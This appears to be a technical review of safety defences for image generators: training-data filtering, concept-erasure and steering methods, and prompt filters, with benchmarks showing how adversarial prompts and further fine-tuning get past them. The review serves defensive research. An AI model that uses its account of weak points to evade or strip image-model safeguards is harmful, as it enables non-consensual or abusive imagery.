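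Stability AI also filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, using a detector from LAION. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made sexual pictures harder to generate and that the company's choices were controversial. Some users wanted the old abilities back. According to The Decoder, chief executive Emad Mostaque replied that users could train the model further on sexual content themselves. He added that no critic had explained why a published model should contain both sexual content and images of children.

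The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made people harder to generate. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a less aggressive filter weeks later. The company trained version 2.0 further on the resulting larger dataset. Its model card for version 2.1 describes the filtering as only a partial remedy.

Developers still filter training data this way. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) kept only pictures with a LAION score below 0.2, which retained over 90% of one popular dataset. It also notes that developers rarely disclose details of their training data, so outsiders usually can't check which threshold a company chose.

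### What a detector leaves behind

A detector that performs well in tests can still miss a very large number of pictures in a web-scale collection. Suppose a developer has 2 billion pictures, of which 3%, or 60 million, are explicit. The developer can choose between two thresholds for the same detector:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 10% |
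| Explicit pictures left in the data | 3 million | 600,000 |
| Harmless pictures removed | 38.8 million | 194 million |
| Explicit share of the remaining data | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The strict threshold leaves a fifth as many explicit pictures but removes another 155 million harmless ones. Many of these would probably be borderline images, such as beach photographs and paintings of nudes, so the model would learn less about bodies and clothing in general.

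The explicit pictures left after filtering are unlikely to be a random sample. If a detector is bad at recognising painted nudes, for example, most of them will stay in the data, and the model can still learn to make them. The effect of a few million missed pictures also depends on how much a model learns from a small share of its data, which the larger of the two studies measured.

### One model trained on seven datasets

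Most image models differ in size, design and training as well as data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of filtering. *No Safe Dose* avoided this problem by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter design on seven datasets. Its lead author works at Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, and at a German university.

The researchers started with 7.94 million AI-made pictures from public collections. They used LlavaGuard, a model that checks pictures against a safety policy, and it flagged 96,000 of them as unsafe. The policy has nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. The researchers removed the flagged pictures to make a dataset with 0% flagged pictures, and duplicated them to make datasets with higher percentages. They also made smaller datasets to separate the effect of the percentage of unsafe pictures from the effect of their number.

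Each finished model then made 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts that invited unsafe content. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Pictures in training data | Unsafe pictures in training data | Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
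| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but only for unsafe prompts. With harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were judged unsafe, and these may be mostly the judge's errors. Three other classifiers gave quite different rates but ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order.

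Filtering reduced sexual pictures more than unsafe pictures in general. Nudity and sexual content together fell by about a third, from 7.7% of the output of the model trained on the original data to 5.1% of the output of the 0% model, while the overall unsafe rate fell by a fifth. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while categories such as humiliation depend more on context.

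The first unsafe pictures had the largest effect. The researchers fitted this curve to the results, where p is the unsafe share of the training data and q the unsafe share of the output, both in percent:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

On this curve, cutting the unsafe share of the data from 9.6% to 4.8% lowers the unsafe share of the output by only about 1 percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowers it by about 5. Removing half the unsafe pictures from a heavily contaminated dataset would therefore do little to reduce unsafe output. The 0.16% left by the lenient threshold in the invented example would add only about 1 point to the output rate. That estimate is rough at best, because the curve has four adjustable numbers for seven results and the researchers tested no share between zero and 0.6%.

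The share of unsafe pictures in the training data appears to matter more than their number. Two of the models were trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the one with the smaller dataset produced more unsafe output (26.2% compared with 20.6%). However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so this model was also trained on each unsafe picture about eight times as often. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on data with a 0.6% unsafe share. Its unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, which supports their explanation, although they ran this test only once.

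Results also varied between training runs. When the researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models several times, the average unsafe rates were 17.7% and 21.8%, but individual results for the 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. (The first row and first column of the published grid are identical for both models, so some entries may be copies. The two models' ranges don't overlap with or without them.)

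### Why unsafe pictures remained

The 0% model still made unsafe pictures, most often from prompts meant to produce nudity. In a random sample of 4,000 prompts, about 400 would have been nudity prompts, and 154 of these produced an unsafe picture. The researchers first suspected the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. Its developers had trained it separately on web text, so filtering pictures could not remove what it had learned. The researchers therefore trained the model again with two other encoders, CLIP and a version of it called SafeCLIP, which its developers had retrained to suppress unsafe concepts.

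| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered data | Unsafe output, original data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP with the original data did better than either of the other encoders with filtered data, so the choice of encoder mattered more than filtering in this experiment. Combining the two measures also worked well. With filtered data, SafeCLIP's unsafe rate was about a third lower than that of ordinary CLIP, which is the fairest comparison because the two encoders have the same design.

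The first version of *No Safe Dose*, from May 2026, concluded that the remaining unsafe output came from the text encoder. The revised version drops that conclusion. The researchers had found a direction in the default encoder's embeddings that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, but removing it did not lower the rate of unsafe output.

Unsafe pictures that the filter missed don't explain much of the remaining unsafe output either. When the researchers kept only pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, they discarded another 14.7% of the data, but the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They now think the image-generating part of the model can combine features from individually safe pictures into an unsafe one. This would explain the results, but they have not shown it directly.

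A model trained on 1.5 million filtered web photographs had an even higher unsafe rate, 23.1%. The researchers did not train a matching model on the unfiltered photographs, so the benefit of filtering real photographs is unknown. This gap matters because commercial developers train on real photographs, while the main experiment used only AI-made pictures. The study also tested only one family of models. Its measures of picture quality showed no decline from filtering, but they would probably not detect a change like the missing women in OpenAI's test.

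Much of the benefit of filtering disappeared with further training. The researchers trained all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The 0% model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the 1.2% model's rose from 20.6% to 26.6%, which narrowed the gap between them from 4 percentage points to 1.3. The extra training may have made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

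### Testing whether filtering can remove a concept

The other study, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Redmiles and Troncoso, 2025), examined whether filtering can stop someone determined to get a particular kind of picture. It focused on proposals to remove all images of children from training data to prevent people from using the models to make sexual abuse material. The researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

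Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that Cretu and colleagues tested more than twenty automatic detection methods, which found about 94% of the pictures with children. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Filtering made the stand-in concept harder to generate, but a determined user could still generate it with modest extra effort. They concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, because further training can bring a concept back even after perfect filtering.

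The filtered models also changed in ways the team had not intended. When asked for a mother, unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. The filtered models drew women without babies, as expected, but the women also looked noticeably older.

Experiments with a stand-in concept can show that filtering fails to remove it, but not exactly how well the result carries over to illegal material, which researchers cannot lawfully generate. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists the effect of incomplete filtering as an open research problem. It also lists how to prevent a model from combining concepts that are harmless on their own, which *No Safe Dose* suggests may be the harder problem.

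### Filtering as a first layer

The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. If attempts are independent and each has a probability p of producing an unwanted picture, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one. Cutting that probability by a third, from 30% to 20%, raises the average from 3.3 attempts to 5. The service then produces a third fewer such pictures for the same number of attempts, but a persistent user needs only a couple more tries.

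On a hosted service, filtering the training data leaves fewer sexual images for later filters to catch. In *No Safe Dose*, it reduced nude and sexual pictures from about 774 to 510 per 10,000. If later filters caught 95% of these pictures in each case, about 39 per 10,000 would reach users without data filtering and about 26 with it. The real gain could be smaller, because the pictures that remain may be harder to recognise.

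For open-weight models, *No Safe Dose* calls training-time measures more durable than filters that users can remove, while Cretu and colleagues found that they offer no protection. The two papers differ mainly in which users they consider. Filtering the training data still affects what people can generate with the model as published, but it can't stop someone willing to train the model further.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that even imperfect obstacles reduce harm. They point out that people made non-consensual sexual images mainly with a few open-weight models trained on data that included pornography, and say they know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for this purpose. OpenAI had filtered DALL-E 2's training data, but it also kept the model on its own servers and checked prompts and pictures, so we can't tell from this history how much of the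 difference came from filtering the data.

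## Removing or suppressing sexual content inside the model

Filtering the training data only helps a developer who is about to train a new model, so researchers have also looked for ways to change existing ones. Some methods steer the model away from sexual content while it makes a picture. Others alter its weights, either by calculating new values directly or by training the model further. In tests on direct requests for pornography, these methods ranged from almost no effect to almost complete suppression. Many also change harmless pictures.

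### Steering each denoising step

Diffusion models usually follow a prompt with the help of classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans described in 2022. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε(z) + s × (ε(z, p) − ε(z))

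Here z is the unfinished picture, ε(z) is the estimate without the prompt, and ε(z, p) is the estimate with it. The guidance scale s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with s = 7.

The simplest defence is a negative prompt, a text n that lists unwanted content. The software uses its estimate in place of the one without a prompt:

ε̂ = ε(z, n) + s × (ε(z, p) − ε(z, n))

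This pushes every picture away from n, including pictures that had nothing to do with it. Schramowski and colleagues designed Safe Latent Diffusion to be more selective. They keep the two ordinary estimates and add a third for S, a text that describes unsafe content:

ε̂ = ε(z) + s × (ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ)

γ = μ × (ε(z, S) − ε(z))

The strength μ varies across the picture, because the software calculates it separately for each number in the estimate. It is 0 where ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) is at or above a threshold λ. Elsewhere it is the size of that difference times a constant, up to a maximum of 1. (The published formula has "max" where this cap needs "min", but the text describes a cap and the released code applies one.)

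In an invented example with a single number, the estimate is 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.40 with the unsafe text. The guidance scale is 5 and λ is 0.01. The estimate with the prompt minus the estimate with the unsafe text is −0.10, which is below λ, so the safety term applies.

| Strength μ | Safety term γ | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary guidance) | 0 | 1.10 |
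| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The prompt and the unsafe text both raise the estimate above 0.10, and ordinary guidance raises it much further. At half strength, the safety term cancels most of that increase. At full strength, it turns the increase into a decrease, so the picture moves away from both the unsafe content and what the user asked for. If the prompt estimate were 0.45, the difference would be 0.05, the safety term's strength would be 0, and guidance would work as usual.

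Safe Latent Diffusion also has a warm-up period, which leaves the first few steps alone so that the picture's composition can form, and a momentum term, which keeps pushing in the same directions as earlier steps. Schramowski and colleagues combined these settings into four presets, from weak to maximum. On I2P, their own set of prompts, the maximum preset cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 9% overall and from 35% to 6% for sexual prompts.

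The method needs three noise estimates per step instead of two, which increases computation by roughly half. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can omit the safety term.

### Editing the link between words and pictures

A second family of methods calculates the new weights directly. The best-known example is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*.

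In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the embedding of every word by two matrices to produce a "key" and a "value". The key helps determine which parts of the picture the word affects, and the value determines what the word contributes there. UCE changes both matrices so that a forbidden word has the same effect as a harmless one.

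The developer chooses a set E of concepts to erase and a set P of concepts to preserve. Every erased concept c gets a target output v*, typically the old output for a harmless phrase or an empty prompt. UCE then finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ_E |Wc − v*|² + Σ_P |Wc − W_old c|²

The first sum penalises erased concepts that miss their targets, and the second penalises changes to preserved concepts. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

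W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ) × (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can evaluate this formula once for each matrix, without any training pictures.

An invented example shows how the edit can go wrong. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the matrix has a single row, (4, 2). "Nude" has the embedding (1, 0), "swimwear" has (1, 1) and "portrait" has (0, 1). The developer wants the output for "nude" to be 0.

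| Concept | Original output | Preserving swimwear only | Preserving swimwear and portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Swimwear | 6 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Portrait | 2 | 6 | 3.33 |

The first edit erases "nude" and leaves "swimwear" unchanged, but it triples the output for "portrait", which the developer forgot to list as a concept to preserve. Once "portrait" is listed, no matrix can erase "nude" and leave both other concepts unchanged. The best compromise changes both harmless concepts and erases "nude" only partly.

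Stable Diffusion's real embeddings have 768 numbers, which leaves far more room to separate concepts, but related concepts still overlap. *Disciplined Diffusion* gives the example of skin, whose texture looks much the same in an ordinary portrait and in a sexual picture. A method that aggressively erases sexual content may therefore damage ordinary portraits.

Later methods try to fix these weaknesses. RECE repeats the edit several times, each time also erasing embeddings that still lead to the unwanted concept. SPEED looks for edits that least affect the concepts the developer wants to keep.

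### Training the model to avoid a concept

The third family uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They make two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other to produce this estimate for the unwanted concept c:

target = ε_old(z) − η × (ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z))

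The frozen copy provides all the values on the right, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and the new model's estimate for c.

With the numbers from the guidance example and η = 1, the target is 0.10 − (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.20. The original model gave 0.40 for the unsafe text, which is 0.30 above the unprompted estimate of 0.10. The new model learns to give −0.20, which is 0.30 below that estimate. ESD therefore builds a kind of negative guidance into the weights. A user can't turn it off in the software, and it adds no computation when the model makes a picture.

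ESD doesn't need a collection of explicit pictures, because the model generates the unfinished images used in training. To erase nudity, the researchers trained the layers outside cross-attention, so that the change would also affect prompts that never mention nudity.

The target only covers the unwanted concept, though, and doesn't directly require the model to preserve anything else. MACE, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), tries to erase many concepts with less damage to the others. The text encoder mixes the meanings of words in the same prompt, so traces of an erased word can remain in the words around it. MACE first removes these traces with a direct calculation similar to UCE's. It then trains a small add-on module for each concept to reduce the model's attention to that concept in the part of the picture where it appears. A final calculation merges the modules while limiting interference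 between them. The researchers used MACE to erase up to 100 concepts at once.

TRCE, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), first edits cross-attention so that an unsafe prompt leads to a safe version of a similar scene. It then fine-tunes the model so that the early denoising steps move toward a safe picture and away from an unsafe one. This second stage can help with prompts whose unsafe meaning the first stage misses.

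### Measuring the effect on harmless pictures

A defence could stop a model from making sexual pictures by ruining all its images, so researchers also test how the defence affects harmless requests. They commonly use two measures.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of 2,048 features. The researchers calculate the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the features in each collection, where the covariance describes how the features vary together. The distance is

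FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If one collection has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has 6 and 4, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5. Lower values mean that the collections are more alike.

The meaning of an FID depends on the reference collection. Zhang and colleagues used pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made from 3,000 harmless captions without any defence. Their FID therefore measures how much a defence changed the pictures, not necessarily how much worse it made them. A defence that made pictures more realistic would also get a higher FID.

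The CLIP score is the average cosine similarity between each picture and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. It falls when pictures no longer match their prompts. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and similar captions. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 30.97 in tests by Zhang and colleagues but 24.56 in *Disciplined Diffusion*. The researchers may have used different versions of CLIP.

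Both sets of captions come from COCO, so the averages include many pictures of food, vehicles and animals. A defence against nudity is more likely to damage medical illustrations or pictures of people in swimwear. Those pictures could change a lot while the average changes only slightly.

### Nine defences on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues applied nine defences to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them with prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt. The table gives the risk ratios that remained and the two quality measures.

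| Defence | Family | Explicit pornography | Violence | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.976 | 0.742 | | 30.97 |
| Negative prompt | Guidance | 0.859 | 0.245 | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Guidance | 0.874 | 0.179 | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| SAFREE | Guidance | 0.879 | 0.232 | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| UCE | Weight editing | 0.618 | 0.375 | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| RECE | Weight editing | 0.399 | 0.200 | 23.05 | 28.35 |
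| SPEED | Weight editing | 0.670 | 0.364 | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| SafetyDPO | Fine-tuning | 0.460 | 0.181 | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | Fine-tuning | 0.190 | 0.011 | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | Fine-tuning | 0.032 | 0.114 | 12.11 | 30.48 |

The three guidance methods barely reduced the risk for explicit prompts, although they worked much better against violence. The result is surprising for Safe Latent Diffusion, which had cut inappropriate pictures from sexual prompts by about five sixths in its developers' own test. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, which are much more direct in T2I-RiskyPrompt than in I2P. A direct request steers the model more strongly toward explicit content, so the safety term has more to counteract.

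Zhang and colleagues also made each defence cover sex, violence, disturbing pictures and illegal activities at once. They gave the guidance methods ten keywords for each unsafe concept, and the long list may have weakened the suppression of nudity. The risk ratio also makes partial improvement hard to see, since a value of 0.874 could mean that anywhere from 44% to 87% of the pictures broke the rules.

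With TRCE, only 3.2% of the explicit prompts could still produce a violating picture. The two text filters had similar results on the same model and prompts, but TRCE doesn't refuse any requests. TRCE was less effective against illegal activities, with a risk ratio of 0.401. MACE reduced that ratio to 0.153 and nearly eliminated violent pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TRCE's training on visual features suits pornographic pictures because they resemble one another more than pictures in the other categories do.

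They conclude that stronger protection usually reduces picture quality. MACE is the clearest example, with the highest (worst) FID by far and a CLIP score almost 6 points below the original model's. RECE suppressed more sexual content than UCE but also changed harmless pictures more. TRCE was an exception, with both the lowest risk for explicit prompts and the best quality scores.

The conclusion depends on one method, TRCE. Across all nine defences, the rank correlation between remaining sexual risk and FID is only about −0.11, where −1 would mean that less risk always came with a higher FID. Without TRCE, the correlation is −0.59, which fits the expected trade-off, although eight methods are too few to establish that trade-off firmly.

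TRCE's good result needs independent confirmation because four of its six developers also worked on the comparison. The comparison team measured picture quality using captions from TRCE's own evaluation. They tested finished versions of TRCE and SafetyDPO from those methods' developers, but trained MACE themselves with their own keywords. None of this shows that the result is wrong, but another team might get better results from the competing methods.

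When Zhang and colleagues used RECE and SafetyDPO to erase cartoon characters or politicians instead of sexual content, both methods left the model unusable.

### Steering diffusion transformers

UCE and similar methods rely on the separate cross-attention layers in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are diffusion transformers, which process pieces of the text and the picture together through many layers. The text and the picture influence each other throughout these layers, so a developer can't just edit one link between them.

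Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, developed a method called SafeDIG for these models. It changes the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next during generation. The researchers first run pairs of safe and harmful prompts through the model and record the difference in activations:

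a = a_safe − a_harmful

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this difference down into a few features. Its encoder E turns a into a code z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder D tries to reconstruct a from the code. Training minimises

|a − D(E(a))|² + λ|z|₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which encourages the encoder to use as few features as possible.

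SafeDIG also has to choose where to intervene. In the early stages, the activations mostly represent the meaning of the prompt, and near the end they are closely tied to texture and layout. The researchers score each candidate position by how well its activations match the harmful category and the developing picture, and by how stable the effect of steering is. They subtract a penalty for computation and for large changes. The highest-scoring position also determines which of two operations SafeDIG uses during generation:

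Blend: a′ = (1 − β) × a + β × â

Repel: a′ = a − κ × (â_harm − a)

Here a is the current activation, â is the autoencoder's reconstruction and â_harm is a reconstruction from harmful features only. The constant β sets the strength of Blend, and κ sets the strength of Repel. If a is 10, â is 4 and β is 0.25, Blend moves the activation from 10 to 8.5. If a is 10, â_harm is 12 and κ is 0.5, Repel moves the activation from 10 to 9.

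To test whether the method can adapt to a new kind of content, Xue and colleagues trained it on six I2P categories, including violence and hate, then froze the encoder and adapted only the decoder to sexual content. They generated ten pictures from each prompt and counted a picture as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. In the table of results for sexual prompts, the "prompts" columns show the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture, and the "pictures" columns show the share of all pictures flagged.

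| Defence | FLUX.1 Dev, prompts | FLUX.1 Dev, pictures | SD 3.5 Large, prompts | SD 3.5 Large, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 16.5% | 68.0% | 29.6% |
| SAFREE | 51.9% | 20.5% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| SAeUron | 48.6% | 14.9% | 75.8% | 26.1% |
| EraseDiff | 42.4% | 15.9% | 65.9% | 29.8% |
| Erasing (apparently ESD) | 49.2% | 15.4% | 48.4% | 19.9% |
| SafeDIG | 30.3% | 8.0% | 44.7% | 16.2% |

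SafeDIG cut the share of flagged pictures by about half on both models, but the share of prompts that produced at least one such picture fell by only a third. The remaining failures were concentrated in certain prompts. If every FLUX picture had carried the same independent 8% chance of being flagged, ten tries would have produced a flagged picture for about 57% of prompts, but the actual share was 30%.

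The other methods did poorly on FLUX, where three of the four increased the share of prompts that produced a flagged picture. Defences for older models may not transfer well to diffusion transformers. However, Xue and colleagues adapted these methods themselves, and the original developers might have found better settings.

These figures also depend on the accuracy of the detectors. If Q16 wrongly flagged harmless pictures about as often as Schramowski and colleagues had estimated (roughly 9%), many of the remaining 8% on FLUX could be false alarms. Without a defence, FLUX produced explicit pictures for 95.5% of the explicit prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt, so its low starting rate here does not show that it blocks direct requests.

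### Blurring only part of a picture

Most of the methods above try to prevent unsafe content from forming. *Disciplined Diffusion*, from May 2026, instead describes a system that finds the unsafe part of a picture and changes only that part. The system first compares the prompt with groups of stored safe and unsafe examples. If the prompt seems unsafe, the generator makes a draft picture that the user doesn't see.

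The system then divides the picture's internal representation into patches and adds noise to one patch at a time. After each change, it measures how much the picture's similarity to the unsafe concept has fallen:

Δ = max(0, similarity before − similarity after)

If the similarity starts at 0.30 and noise in a patch on a figure's chest lowers it to 0.22, that patch scores 0.08. If noise in a patch of sky lowers it only to 0.29, that patch scores 0.01. The software chooses the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones and blurs the patches above it. A false alarm should therefore blur part of a harmless picture instead of blocking all of it.

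The researchers tested the system on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 931 nudity-related prompts from I2P, two sets of adversarial prompts and a large set of sexually explicit prompts. They measured the nudity removal rate, the percentage by which a defence reduces the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detects. They used 25,000 COCO images and their captions for harmless pictures.

| Defence | Nudity removed on I2P | CLIP score on harmless captions |
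|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.56 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 12.1% | 24.57 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 44.7% | 24.17 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 71.1% | 23.57 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 82.6% | 23.03 |
| ESD | 63.9% | 23.97 |
| SafeGen | 92.7% | 24.33 |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 96.7% | 24.45 |

The four Safe Latent Diffusion rows are better evidence of a trade-off than a comparison of unrelated methods would be, because they differ only in the settings of one method. Each stronger preset removed more nudity but made harmless pictures match their captions less well. SafeGen and Disciplined Diffusion did better than the strongest preset on both measures. Both look for explicit regions in the picture, so they can leave more of a harmless picture unchanged.

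Disciplined Diffusion's lead is less certain than the table suggests. On one of the adversarial sets, the researchers report a removal rate of 99.5% in the main comparison but 92.8% for the full system in a later test of its components. They don't explain this 6.7-point difference, which is much larger than the 1.3-point lead over SafeGen on that set.

The results are also less favourable on a second measure. At the default setting, between 14% and 20% of the prompts in the four unsafe sets still led to pictures that the Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged as harmful. Some of these may be false alarms. But a removal rate counts body parts across a whole collection, so it can be high even if a fair number of prompts still fail.

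It is also unclear exactly what the system does to a picture. The formulas describe a blur, but the researchers write that the outputs are not blurred. They also describe a partly nude pair who appear fully clothed in the new version, which blurring alone could not do. Other researchers would need the code to find out which description matches the tested system.

### Suppressing content and removing it

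Researchers have often recovered content that a defence seemed to have erased from a model. The formulas for UCE and ESD help explain why. UCE changes how a model responds to a list of concepts, and ESD trains it to give a different estimate for one concept, but neither formula requires the rest of the network to lose what it has learned about naked bodies.

A defence suppresses content if the model stops producing it under the conditions of a test. Removal is a much stronger claim, because the model would have to behave as if it had never learned the content. *Disciplined Diffusion* mentions an example from earlier research, in which a model trained to forget churches stopped drawing steeples but still drew the rest of the building recognisably. A detector for steeples alone would have missed what remained of the church.

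Zhang and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 3, which seems to have some suppression built in, sometimes produced merely suggestive pictures from explicit prompts. A test that checks for exposed body parts would record this as an improvement, but it would still be a failure for a service that also prohibits suggestive pictures.

Tests of these defences have become more demanding. Developers now often use prompts worded differently from the text they gave the erasure method. They also use adversarial prompts, as in *Disciplined Diffusion*, and generate several images from each prompt. Xue and colleagues trained their method on some categories and tested how well it transferred to another with limited extra data. RECE searches for remaining traces as part of the erasure process.

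Even so, many of these tests are easier to pass than they sound. *Disciplined Diffusion*, for example, used adversarial prompts from earlier research, so nobody had searched for prompts that defeat this system.

The most direct test of removal would compare the edited model with one never trained on sexual content. Developers could give both the same further training on harmless images, then measure how often each produced sexual images. *No Safe Dose* found that harmless further training can raise the rate of unsafe images even in a model trained on filtered data, so a developer who tested only the edited model might mistake a similar rise for proof that the erasure had failed.

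Suppression may still be enough on a hosted service, where users can't change the weights. It offers less protection in an open-weight model, because users can train the edited weights further.

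## Experiments with stronger filters around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and improve the filters around it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several replacements for keyword lists and fixed similarity thresholds. Some are better classifiers, and others alter the prompt or monitor the image as the model generates it. Most did well in their creators' tests, but those tests rarely included an attacker who knew how the filter worked.

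### DiffGuard, a trained prompt classifier

In 2024 El Khader and colleagues released DiffGuard, a prompt filter in three sizes, the largest with 125 million parameters. They found few public collections of unsafe prompts, so they trained the classifier on text that wasn't written for image generators: captions of explicit web pictures, abusive Wikipedia comments, descriptions of film scenes from a guide for parents, and titles of gore videos.

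The researchers tested DiffGuard on the prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The medium-sized version had a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, compared with 87% and 78% for the best earlier filter. But the figures for the earlier filters came from Qu and colleagues, and those filters checked images, while DiffGuard checked prompts.

In a second table, the same version has a false positive rate of 4.5% and a miss rate of 6.1%. At those rates, if 1% of a service's prompts broke the rules, about 83% of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

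Before a filter classifies a prompt, software can convert capitals to lower case and remove punctuation, numbers and web addresses. For the smallest version, this cut false positives from 29.7% to 10.1% with almost no change in misses.

El Khader and colleagues also tested DiffGuard on two collections of prompts that other researchers had made to get past other filters. The medium-sized version missed 20.1% of the unsafe prompts in one collection and 1% in the other. The largest version missed 3.8% in the first. Nobody searched for prompts that would defeat DiffGuard.

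### PromptSan, which alters risky prompts

DiffGuard can only accept or reject a prompt. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptSan, which changes a risky prompt so that the user still gets a picture.

The first version works on the embeddings of the individual words. A small classifier estimates the probability C that the prompt is harmful. If C is low, the prompt passes unchanged. Otherwise, the software calculates a loss,

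L = −log(1 − C)

and measures how strongly each word's embedding e affects it. It selects the 10% of words with the greatest effect and adjusts their embeddings in several small steps:

e ← e − η × ∂L/∂e

where η sets the size of each step. In this invented example, each embedding is a single number, and "nude" affects the classifier ten times as strongly as "beach":

| Step | "Nude" | "Beach" | Probability of harm |
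|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31% |

With a threshold of 50%, the prompt passes after two steps. The generator still receives "beach" unchanged, along with an embedding that may no longer match any real word.

The researchers acknowledge that this version is too slow for services that need quick results, and that a prompt can pass the text classifier and still produce a harmful picture. PromptSan's second version adds a soft prompt of 20 embeddings, which the software learns in training. These affect the generator as extra words would, but they don't have to correspond to any words. During training, an image classifier checks the generated pictures to find which embeddings matter most, and a text classifier guides the changes to those. In use, the system adds the soft prompt only to prompts that the text classifier flags.

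The researchers tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. NudeNet's total includes bellies, armpits and feet, which make up 45% of the detections when no defence is used. Most nudity rules allow these, so the last column leaves them out.

| Defence | All detections | Without bellies, armpits and feet |
|---|---|---|
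| None | 659 | 364 |
| ESD | 79 | 25 |
| MACE | 77 | 21 |
| PromptSan, adjusted words | 43 | 25 |
| PromptSan, soft prompt | 38 | 13 |

By the narrower count, adjusting words worked no better than the two earlier methods that change the model's weights. The soft prompt still performed best, but by only eight detections across thousands of prompts.

Combining the two versions did not help. Adjusting the words first and then adding the soft prompt left 47 detections, and the reverse order left 201. The researchers suspect that the soft prompt caused errors in the classifier meant to find the risky words. Developers who stack safeguards should therefore test them together, since one can interfere with another.

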